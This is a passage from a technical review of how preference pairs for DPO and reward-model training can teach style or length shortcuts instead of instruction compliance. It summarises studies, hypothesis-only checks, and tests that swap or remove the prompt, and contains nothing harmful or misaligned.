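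Tripling the compliance gap improves this ratio as much as collecting nine times as many pairs. If $s$ is the combined effect of many small, independent differences, then $s^2$ is proportional to their number, and removing a third of them improves the ratio as much as collecting 1.5 times as many pairs. Revision in SPaR removed about a third, judging by the similarity scores. This may be why closeness had the smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' data, and why it mattered most when the compliance gap was small.

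The calculation applies only to irrelevant differences that are unrelated to the label. If GPT-4-turbo writes every chosen response, its habits push the reward in the same direction each time, so their total effect also grows in proportion to $n$. Removing them can then be worth far more than 1.5 times the data, as the control with fresh answers suggests.

Other advice about contrast does not separate the two distances. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score responses from 0 to 9 for overall quality. It recommends pairs with moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points and high absolute scores. Applying its rules for choosing pairs raised the average score on six benchmarks by about 2.5 points. But the responses came from 17 models, and when two responses come from different models, a large gap in overall quality probably comes with large differences in style. Kim and colleagues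 could widen the compliance gap without changing which model wrote the responses.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the rejected ones matter less. In its account, contrast between the two helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. Once there is enough contrast, making the rejected responses worse should add little.

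Kim and colleagues' results fit the last point better than the others. For independent pairs, widening the gap from one constraint to two added 2.7 points on IFEval, and widening it from two to three added 1.6, so the returns diminished. But the gap widened only because the rejected responses got worse, while the chosen ones stayed equally compliant. When the gap stayed the same, better chosen responses made little difference. With four-constraint prompts and independent pairs, a chosen response meeting three constraints and a rejected one meeting none gave 79.0, while a chosen response meeting all four and a rejected one meeting one gave 79.2.

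The trained model wrote all these responses, so the chosen ones could teach it little beyond what it could already do. Chosen responses from a stronger writer could teach it more, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* covers that case. Even then, the control with fresh GPT-4-turbo answers shows that a model can learn the wrong contrast when the chosen responses are excellent.

### Drawing responses from more models

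If using a fixed pair of models makes style predictive of the preferred response, using more models should help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this on the prompts of an existing preference dataset. The researchers first replaced its responses with ones from a single pair of models, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred, and repeated this with five different pairs. They then used their three-tier pool of nine models. They compared the results with those from the original dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models.

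The table gives the change in IFEval score, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Score before training | One pair of writers (average of five) | Nine writers, no judge | Original pool with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.2% | +2.3 | +6.4 | +9.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.9% | +2.7 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% | 0.0 | +9.1 | +13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | +1.0 | +2.3 | +3.1 |

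The gains were smaller when averaged across seven benchmarks, which also cover mathematics, coding and knowledge. By this measure, using nine writers beat the average single pair for three of the four models, and Mistral gained almost nothing from either approach.

Models trained on responses from a single pair of writers were about 27 percentage points more accurate during training at telling chosen from rejected responses, but they improved less on the benchmarks. We would expect this if they had learned to recognise the writer.

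The researchers changed the number of writers without directly controlling style. They considered direct control impractical because the relevant features vary between kinds of prompt and nobody can list them all in advance. The comparison therefore changes several things at once, and the compliance gap may be the most important. The researchers sorted the nine models into tiers using benchmark scores that included IFEval. On average, the writer of the chosen response scored about 30 points higher on IFEval than the writer of the rejected one. The difference was only 4 points for the single pair of Gemma models with 27 and 9 billion parameters. The wider gap in compliance could produce much of the improvement even if style did no harm.

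A less prominent result in the same paper tests diversity more cleanly. The researchers pooled seven models they had already used in the single pairs. Compared with the average single pair, pooling raised the IFEval gain from 2.7 to 8.0 points for Gemma-2-2B, barely changed it for Qwen1.5-4B, and slightly lowered it for Qwen2-1.5B and Mistral-7B. Diversity by itself therefore seems to help less reliably than the main comparison suggests.

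Length differences may help explain why some single pairs worked better than others. The chosen response was longer in 81% to 87% of examples from the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but in only 44% to 48% of those from the two OLMo pairs. The best single pair for IFEval was the OLMo pair with 32 billion and 1 billion parameters, which raised the score by an average of 4.7 points across the four trained models. The other OLMo pair raised it by an average of only 1.8 points, so the lack of a length cue can't fully explain the best pair's result.

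The learning rates also differed. High rates often damaged models trained on the newly generated pairs, so the researchers searched a lower range for those datasets than for the original one. This made the comparison fairer to the new data, but the lower rates may also have limited how much those models improved.

### Changing the instruction

A developer can get a response that fails an instruction by having the model answer an altered version of that instruction, rather than by revising an existing response. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits an instruction into its constraints, deletes about 30% of them and has the same model answer both versions. The response to the full instruction is the chosen one, and the response to the shortened instruction is the rejected one. During training, both are treated as answers to the full instruction.

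Huang and colleagues object to independent samples because, they argue, a model's responses to the same instruction vary too little to provide a real failure. This is nearly the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' objection, but both can be right, since two samples may miss the same constraint and still differ in wording throughout.

Deleting constraints doesn't guarantee a correct label. In the paper's illustration, the instruction asks for a four-line poem about the night that doesn't mention the moon or stars. The chosen poem begins with "Moonlight", and the rejected poem mentions stars. The chosen poem is still better because the rejected one has only three lines, but the pair provides no useful training signal about the ban on moons and stars.

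The method also gives more weight to tokens that seem to reflect the missing constraints. The table shows the share of CFBench instructions for which a judge model found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct met every constraint. One column uses instructions that the model generated, and the other uses instructions from an existing dataset.

| Method | Generated instructions | Existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
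| No further training | 24% | 24% |
| Independent pairs, self-judged | 26% | 27% |
| Independent pairs, more detailed self-judging | 28% | 29% |
| Deleted constraints, equal token weights | 28% | 30% |
| Deleted constraints, adjusted token weights | 32% | 30% |
| Self-corrected responses | 20% | 23% |

Without the token weights, deleting constraints did no better, or only slightly better, than independent pairs with more detailed judging. The weights produced the clearer advantage on generated instructions.

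In the last row, the model wrote an answer and then corrected it to make the chosen response. This resembles SPaR, but without a specially trained refiner or a search for a revision that passes. Training on these pairs made the model worse, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21% to 8% or less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can't correct its own responses to complex instructions, and a revised pair is useful only if the revision is better than the original.

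Huang and colleagues also tried replacing constraints with their opposites or with unrelated ones. Both methods did worse than deleting constraints, which the researchers attribute to rejected responses that differed too much from the chosen ones.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, change constraints more systematically. They rewrite one constraint so that the new set of acceptable responses contains the old set (or the reverse), partly overlaps with it, or doesn't overlap with it at all. For example, "at most 300 words" could become "at most 400", "between 200 and 400" or "at least 500". They then sample responses that satisfy one instruction or both and pair them under each instruction.

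The method aims to teach the model many variations of a constraint. It can also counteract irrelevant features, as adding length limits to existing pairs can, because the same two stories can swap labels when the instruction changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, removing the rewrites with no overlap did the most harm, lowering the IFEval score from 90.7 to 82.9.

The comparison between the method and SPaR used repeated rounds of DPO for both and measured the share of instructions for which the model met every constraint. IFBench is a newer and harder benchmark of constraints that programs can check.

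| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| | SPaR | 72.2 | 33.7 | 29.6 |
| | Rewritten IFEval prompts | 76.9 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| | Rewritten IFBench prompts | 75.0 | 28.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No further training | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| | SPaR | 79.9 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
| | Rewritten IFEval prompts | 85.8 | 27.6 | 52.5 |
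| | Rewritten IFBench prompts | 84.7 | 26.0 | 52.6 |

Rewriting instructions did better than SPaR on IFEval and FollowBench, but not on IFBench. The IFEval result needs some care because one version was trained on 433 of the benchmark's own prompts and tested on the other 108, which have the same types of constraint. The version trained on IFBench prompts avoided that overlap and kept most of the advantage. However, the 4.7-point lead over SPaR on Qwen amounts to only about five of the 108 test prompts.

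SPaR's 21-point fall on FollowBench is odd, since Cheng and colleagues reported gains on the same benchmark with other models. SPaR may transfer badly to Qwen2.5, or the reproduction may have gone wrong. SPaR also relies on the model's own judgement to label responses, whereas Li and colleagues have a stronger model write a separate program to check each constraint. Better labels alone could explain much of the difference in results.

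The same paper reports results for an earlier dataset in which a teacher model corrected a student's responses. Training on this dataset with DPO gave a slightly higher average across four benchmarks than training on independent pairs, 54.2 against 53.4 for Qwen and 58.2 against 56.6 for Llama. On IFEval, it scored lower by 1.6 points for Qwen and 4.6 for Llama. The dataset has its own prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision either.

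### The comparison still missing

To measure the effect of irrelevant differences alone, we would need pairs that match in everything else. A researcher could take a response that misses two of four constraints and have the same model revise it until a verifier confirms that it meets all four. They would then sample separate responses from that model until one also meets all four. Pairing each successful response with the original failure would give two datasets with the same prompts, rejected responses and compliance gaps, and with accurate labels. The researcher would have to exclude from both datasets any prompt on which the model never succeeds without revision.

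A third dataset could again use separately sampled responses, but balance length, formatting and other measurable features between the chosen and rejected responses. If it did as well as the revised pairs, the harm would come mainly from features that predict the label. If it did no better than the unbalanced samples, the more likely cause would be ordinary noise or an unmeasured predictive feature. Kim and colleagues come closest to this design, but their pairs share only an opening.

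Another limitation is that most of the models have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which reached 86.1 on IFEval, compared with 85.7 for the same model trained with AutoIF's independent pairs. AutoIF uses different prompts and verifiers, so that small gap is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It removed 11% to 14% of CFBench failures at every size, but they didn't compare it with independent pairs at those sizes.

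It is unclear whether irrelevant differences matter more or less for a stronger model. Such a model may recognise compliance more reliably and so rely less on length or style as a clue. But it also makes fewer mistakes, so its failed responses may miss only one constraint, and Kim and colleagues found that closer pairs helped most in that case.

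## Checking a preference dataset before training

Comparing datasets by training a model on each one takes a lot of time and compute. Some checks take less of both because they need only the response pairs. They test how well we can predict which response was chosen without looking at whether either response follows the instruction.

### Hiding the instruction

The broadest check is to train a classifier to predict which response in a pair is preferred, with the instruction removed. If the two responses appear in random order, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the classifier reaches 80% on new pairs, a language model could also learn to rank most pairs correctly without using the instruction. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a reward model's training loss can fall even if the model ignores the prompt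 completely.

The idea comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34.3% for always picking the most common label. *HypoNLI* (2020) credits three papers from 2018 with finding that labels can often be predicted without the premise.

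The hypotheses that the crowd workers wrote contained clues to their labels. Many contradictions contained words like "nobody" or "no", and many implied hypotheses replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses that were neither implied nor contradicted tended to be longer. Three full inference models scored 85% to 87% on the SNLI test set, but only 69% to 73% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

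Text written by language models also contains clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model worked much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones. If models share writing patterns, collecting responses from more models may remove fewer clues from preference data than we hope.

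In natural language inference data, a hypothesis alone should not predict its label, but some responses in preference data are bad whatever the instruction was, such as a story that breaks off halfway. A classifier that sees the responses without the instruction therefore normally scores above 50%. It can sometimes detect compliance too. If all 1,000 prompts require the ending "The devil is in the details", the classifier can find the compliant story by looking for that sentence. The labels are correct, but a model can fit them by always writing the sentence, so the data do not teach it to read the instruction.

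Repeating every pair under a second instruction that reverses the label prevents a model from predicting the label from the responses alone. Any rule based only on the responses then has an accuracy of exactly 50%. Adding a length limit to the instruction can reverse the label in this way.

### Running the check

A basic version of the check has five steps:

1. Divide the data into training and test sets by prompt, so that all pairs from one prompt stay together. A ranking of nine responses puts each response in eight pairs, and with a random split the classifier could simply remember which responses usually win.
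2. Shuffle the order of the two responses, or describe each pair by the differences between their features.
3. Measure how well each feature predicts the label on its own, counting a pair as half right if the two responses are equal on that feature.
4. Train classifiers on more and more information, starting with length, then adding other style features, then the full text of both responses, and finally the instruction.
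5. Repeat the measurements for each kind of prompt.

If the dataset contains the same two responses under opposite instructions, both copies also need to be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can memorise the label of one copy and get the other wrong, which pushes its accuracy below 50%.

A program can compute many of the features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures length in characters and lexical diversity as the number of distinct tokens divided by the total. For sycophancy, it uses a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much a response agrees with or flatters the user. Some features overlap. For example, longer texts repeat more words, so lexical diversity partly measures length.

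The classifier in the fourth step must be able to combine the instruction with the responses. A weighted sum of separate instruction and response features can't do this, because both responses have the same instruction, so the instruction features add the same amount to both scores.

The fifth step matters because opposite biases can cancel in the total, as bold type did in the earlier example with mathematics and stories. For instruction following, grouping prompts by constraint also helps. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts set a word limit, and the shorter response wins in 90% of those pairs. In the other 800, length is irrelevant, but the longer response wins in 65% of pairs. Overall, the longer response wins in 540 pairs, or 54%, which looks harmless.

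Accuracy measured on a small group of test pairs is noisy. For a feature unrelated to the label, 95% of measured accuracies fall within about 3 percentage points of 50% with 1,000 test pairs, and within about 10 points with 100. Trying many features makes it more likely that one will match the labels by chance, so it is safer to look for suspicious features in one part of the data and measure them in another.

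For some constraints, we can also delete the part of the response that decides compliance. If a verifier labelled the stories by their last sentence, we can remove that sentence from every story and train a classifier to predict the labels from the rest. Any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the required ending.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response in ordinary preference data did about as well on RewardBench as those trained on full responses. Perhaps a good response is usually recognisable from its opening. But the first half of a story doesn't reveal whether the story has the right final sentence, so data like these may contain little information about endings.

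### Length and formatting in generated pairs

The generated datasets in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* show how much the choice of models affects length. The top row of the table is the original dataset, in which a judge ranked responses from many models.

| Writer of the chosen response | Writer of the rejected response | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
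|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Many models | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Always picking the longer response would pick out the chosen response in about 82% of the Qwen pairs, but only 55% of the pairs in the judged pool. The size of the length difference matters too, since training tends to give more weight to larger differences. For example, if a reviser only adds a missing final sentence, the chosen response is longer in every pair, but by just a few words.

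Deleting the pairs that length predicts correctly can create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this problem in natural language inference data, where removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word mostly indicate the other two labels. Similarly, if the chosen response is longer in 820 of 1,000 preference pairs and we delete those 820, it is shorter in all of the remaining 180.

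Keeping the 180 pairs and a random 180 of the other 820 would balance length but discard 64% of the data. Giving each of the 820 a weight of about 0.22 would balance it without discarding any. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reduces the influence of examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Removing this adjustment lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. That probably understates the benefit, because the same clues help in both SNLI's training and test data.

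#### Style without length

The OLMo pairs have almost no length bias, so *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* looks at formatting instead. In answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers recorded 11 features, including bold type, bullet points, a boxed answer and a row of four hash signs before the answer. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using only these features, keeping all responses to the same problem in the same fold.

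They report the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random response from the chosen set higher than a random one from the rejected set, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC compares chosen and rejected responses across different prompts as well as within pairs, so it can differ from accuracy within pairs. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 0.9 and 0.6 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The classifier ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy within pairs is 100%. But the second pair's chosen response scores lower than the first pair's rejected response, so only three of the four possible comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 75%.

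The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for another pair of models, which the researchers included to show how extreme the bias can get. At 100%, formatting alone is enough to identify the chosen response in every preference pair.

Some of these markers might be part of the answer format that a prompt asks for. A weaker model may forget a required marker more often than a stronger one, and then the marker shows compliance. The researchers are therefore not quite right that a required marker would appear in both responses and so could not distinguish them. Measuring each marker separately in prompts that ask for it and prompts that don't would settle whether it reflects compliance.

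Tests for reward models can have the same fault. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions put the answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could do well on those pairs using the formatting alone.

#### A result closer to chance

Style-classifier accuracies in the low 60s are harder to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response meets a particular user's needs and the rejected one does not. The researchers trained two style classifiers on these pairs, with no user in both the training and test sets. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used response length, sentence length, sentence count, punctuation and lexical diversity. Their accuracies ranged from 61% to 65% across three subject areas.

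The style classifiers scored clearly above chance, although the researchers are right that style does not reliably identify the chosen response. The best reward model they tested reached 76% without information about the user, about twice as far above chance as the classifiers. The classifiers had the advantage, though, of training on the benchmark's own pairs.

The paper also measures the word overlap between each response and the user's requirements. In one subject area, the overlap score was 0.317 for chosen responses and 0.179 for rejected ones, and results were similar in the other areas. The researchers treat this as evidence that chosen and rejected responses differ in whether they meet the requirements. The evidence is only suggestive, because a response can repeat the words of a requirement without meeting it.

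### What similarity measures miss

Token overlap and edit distance measure how much the responses in a pair differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other.

Token overlap and edit distance can disagree. In the four datasets that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built, pairs of answers from other models had less than half the token overlap of pairs sampled from Llama, but a slightly lower edit distance. Edit distance tends to grow with the length of the texts. Token overlap ignores word order and repetition, so moving a paragraph from the start of a story to the end leaves the overlap at 100% but can require hundreds of edits.

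Neither measure shows whether the remaining difference concerns compliance. Changing "details" to "detail" in the required ending breaks the constraint with one edit, while replacing the whole plot takes thousands of edits and may not affect compliance. If a reviser added "indeed" to every chosen story, the pairs would still be nearly identical, but that one word would predict every label.

For revised pairs, examining the edits themselves is more informative. Counting added and removed words across the dataset shows which ones revisers change often. If a verifier is available, we can also undo one edit at a time and recheck the response. If the response still passes, the edit wasn't needed to satisfy the constraint, though it may have improved the response in other ways.

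### What human votes reward

Human preferences raise the same problem on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models. In 2024 it introduced style control, which adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1\Delta_1 + \dots + \gamma_k\Delta_k\big)$$

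Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $\Delta$ is a difference between their answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and each $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. If model A wins 60% of votes against model B, the observed margin is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If A's answers are always one unit longer and each unit adds 0.25 to the margin, subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.16, so A would win about 54% of votes against answers of equal length.

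If longer answers win because they cover more of what the user asked for, correcting for length also removes some credit for real quality. The correction doesn't account for features left out of the formula, such as flattery, so these still count towards a model's strength.

Tuning models for these votes became a public dispute in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation. It wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the released version, which ranked 32nd. Style probably explains part of the gap, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

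#### Finding the features automatically

Style control works only for features that someone thought to include. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features without listing them in advance. They turn the text of each response into a numerical representation, subtract one response's representation from the other's in each pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then writes a short description of each feature based on pairs where it is strong. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the preference label when length is held constant.

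Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, formatting such as headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Preferences varied between datasets. For example, Reddit users favoured jokes, while the labellers of two other datasets disliked them.

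In the Community Alignment dataset, direct and relevant answers had a 36-point advantage, but answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a 48-point disadvantage. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompts, so the labellers were probably penalising answers that went off topic, which is a reasonable judgement about compliance. A reward model trained on the data might still learn to penalise answers about sustainability when a user asks about it.

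The features predicted human choices with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. In a separate test using the full text representations, including the prompt did not consistently improve predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because responses often reveal the request, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". The representations capture the general meaning of a text and may miss exact requirements such as a word limit, so this result does not show that voters ignore instructions.

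### Predictive features that training may not use

A model may not learn a feature that predicts the label. In the story pairs with random label errors, for example, length predicted the label, but the best fit gave length no weight.

Before training, if a verifier can measure compliance, we can predict the preference labels from compliance alone, then add length and see whether predictions on new pairs improve. If they do, the labellers may like length for its own sake, or length may reflect a part of the task that the verifier doesn't check. If they don't, length could still affect a language model that is bad at recognising compliance.

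A low score does not prove that the dataset is safe either, because a language model can detect a habitual phrase or a favourite kind of plot that a classifier with 11 formatting features can't.

Some of the differences a classifier finds without seeing the instruction are legitimate. In an example from *Personalized RewardBench*, one user's requirements include communicating with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages a constructive conversation, while the rejected one drifts into technical details. Most people would prefer the chosen answer, so a reward model can pick it without information about the user. A language model given the user's requirements was right on 98% to 99% of the pairs in each subject area, compared with at most 76% for reward models without them. The difference roughly indicates how much the labels depend on the requirements, although the models also differ in ability.

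To find out whether a model uses a feature, we have to train the model and test it, ideally after changing the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to their training data and reduces them by adding pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature is the rejected one. Movva and colleagues instead reversed up to 1,000 existing LMArena votes, those in which users had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores stayed about the same.

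## Testing a reward model by changing the instruction or the wording

A feature can predict the labels in a dataset without affecting the reward, so the trained reward model has to be tested separately. Most of these tests change one part of the model's input, keep the rest the same and compare the scores. The table lists three such changes.

| Change | What stays the same | What a reward that tracks compliance should do |
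|---|---|---|
| Replace the instruction | Both responses | Favour whichever response complies with the new instruction |
| Reword, reformat or retell a response | The instruction, and whether the response complies | Keep the score about the same |
| Break one constraint | Everything else | Lower the score |

A bad reward can pass any one of these tests. A reward that gives every response the same score is unaffected by rewording. One that favours length gives a lower score to a story that has lost its final sentence, but only because the story is shorter. One that checks only the topic changes its score correctly when a request for a recipe replaces a request for a story, but not when the prompt asks for a different ending.

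### Two instructions and two responses

Suppose instruction A asks for a story that ends with "The devil is in the details", and instruction B asks for one that ends with "The proof is in the pudding". Response a is Little Red Riding Hood with the first ending, and response b is Hansel and Gretel with the second. Response a therefore complies only with A, and response b only with B. A reward model gives these scores:

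| | Response a | Response b | Margin for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Instruction B | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The model would pass an ordinary accuracy test that contained only the pair under instruction A. But switching to instruction B, which requires the other ending, hardly changes the margin, and the model then gives the wrong story a 57% chance of being preferred.

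We can split the preference for response a into a part that ignores the instruction, $F$, and a part that depends on it, $G$:

$$F = \frac{0.4 + 0.3}{2} = 0.35 \qquad\qquad G = \frac{0.4 - 0.3}{2} = 0.05$$

The margin for response a is $F+G$ under instruction A and $F-G$ under instruction B. The model ranks the pair correctly under both instructions only if $G$ is larger than the size of $F$. Here $G$ is one seventh of that size.

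$F$ doesn't have to be zero. If Little Red Riding Hood is the better story, a reward that also measures general quality should favour it a little. With margins of 2 under A and −1 under B, for example, $F$ is 0.5 and $G$ is 1.5, and the model still ranks both pairs correctly. To rule out story quality, we can compare two copies of one story that differ only in the last sentence. Any remaining $F$ is a preference for one sentence over the other.

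Comparing one response's scores under two instructions can be misleading, because the general level of scores for a prompt is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score under instruction B would leave the loss unchanged. When B replaces A, response a drops from 3.0 to 2.8, which could look like a penalty for the wrong ending, but response b also drops, from 2.6 to 2.5, even though its ending is now right. The arbitrary level cancels only when we compare the margins between responses under each instruction.

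Verifiers make such tests easy to build. Whenever two sampled responses each meet a constraint that the other doesn't, those two constraints can serve as instructions A and B.

### Removing the instruction

A cruder test is to delete the instruction. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried this on mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH500 and other benchmarks. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so the overall level of the scores is meaningful here.

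In one experiment, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and a Skywork reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored them. Of three changes to the problem statement, deleting it changed the scores least, replacing it with a different problem changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting each solution down to its final answer also changed the scores a lot. Xu and colleagues show the size of these changes only in plots.

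Each reward model scores $N$ solutions to a problem and picks the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of picks that are correct, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | $N$ | No selection | Normal selection | Problem deleted | Wrong problem attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
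| Llama, 8B, trained on final outcomes | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8B, trained on individual steps | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the problem removed from their input, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of their benefit over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the role of understanding the problem is overstated.

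The last column is evidence against the stronger version of this claim. When the wrong problem is attached, hardly any of the solutions answer it, so a perfect reward model would give them all low scores. Its picks would then be more or less random, and right about as often as with no selection. Both Llama models behaved roughly like this, so their scores clearly depend on the problem when it is provided. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its benefit, which suggests that part of its score does not depend on the problem. But that benefit was only 2.1 points to begin with, so chance could account for much of the difference.

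Deleting the problem probably does little harm because solutions tend to repeat it. A solution that begins "She has 12 apples and gives away 5" contains most of what a model needs to check the arithmetic. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) offers loose evidence for this. It uses a decoder that recovers prompts from responses. The decoder distinguished chosen responses from stylistic rewrites of them with up to 87.7% accuracy, but distinguished chosen from rejected responses only about 50% of the time. Rejected responses therefore seem to reveal the prompt about as well as chosen ones do.

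This limits how far the mathematics results carry over to instruction following. A story about a wolf doesn't reveal that the prompt required a particular last sentence. If deleting that requirement barely changed the reward margin between a compliant story and a non-compliant one, the reward would almost certainly be tracking something other than compliance. The same result would be less worrying in mathematics. Some constraints are easier to guess from the response, though, such as a requirement to write entirely in capitals.

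A missing prompt is also an unusual input, which alone may change the score. Changing a detail of the prompt avoids this problem. The nearest equivalent in the mathematics experiments is replacing the numbers, which resembles changing "three bullet points" to "four". This changed the scores a lot, which is encouraging, but a compliance test also has to check that they moved in the right direction.

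### Swapping in other instructions

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two datasets that its developers had used for training. They kept the responses and replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The reward margins stayed centred on their original values, so most of each margin came from the responses alone.

This test is weaker than the one with two endings. If the prompt asks for tax advice, both fairy tales fail to follow it, so a reward model that still scores the better-written one higher is not obviously wrong. Under instruction B, one of the stories does what the prompt asks, so a correct margin has to reverse.

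Mao and colleagues use the swapped prompts to split a margin into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. If $M(x)$ is the margin between two responses under prompt $x$, the prompt-free part is the number $F$ for which

$$\text{average over prompts of } \sigma\big(M(x) - F\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting $F$ leaves a remainder that favours neither response on average. A computer can find $F$ quickly by trial and error, because the left side always falls as $F$ rises. For instructions A and B with equal weight, $F$ is 0.35, the same as the plain average. The two methods differ when one margin is extreme. If a third prompt gave a margin of 9, the plain average would rise to 3.23, but this method would give about 1.45, because the logistic function levels off and limits the influence of any one prompt.

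The result depends heavily on how much weight each prompt gets. If the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses are available, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely that model was to write both responses to it. Otherwise, they give the real prompt a fixed weight and share the rest equally among the random ones. Giving the real prompt all the weight would make the whole margin count as prompt-free, even for a perfect reward, so a prompt-free share means little unless we know the weights. The split also assumes that the two parts simply add up, which Mao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

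Two of their training experiments, both with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, show what the split can detect. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free part grew quickly for those pairs and fell for the other 20%, as we would expect if the model increasingly preferred longer responses. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free part raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

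In the second experiment, Mao and colleagues copied half of the pairs, added to each copied prompt a request for the longest or shortest possible response, and reversed the label. These copies should have forced the model to use the prompt, but the prompt-free part came to favour responses that the original labels had marked as worse. RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the copies. Prioritising pairs with a small prompt-free part restored accuracy to 51.6%. Their explanation is that the length requests are easier to learn than the original preferences and displace them. RewardBench doesn't test length requests, so the model may have learned to follow those. Still, the result suggests that pairs with reversed labels can damage a small model's other preferences.

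Mao and colleagues don't apply their method to DPO, because the implicit reward can be very unstable when a response is unrelated to the prompt. This should be less of a problem for two stories of the same kind with different endings, since either story is a plausible reply to either instruction.

### Changing the wording

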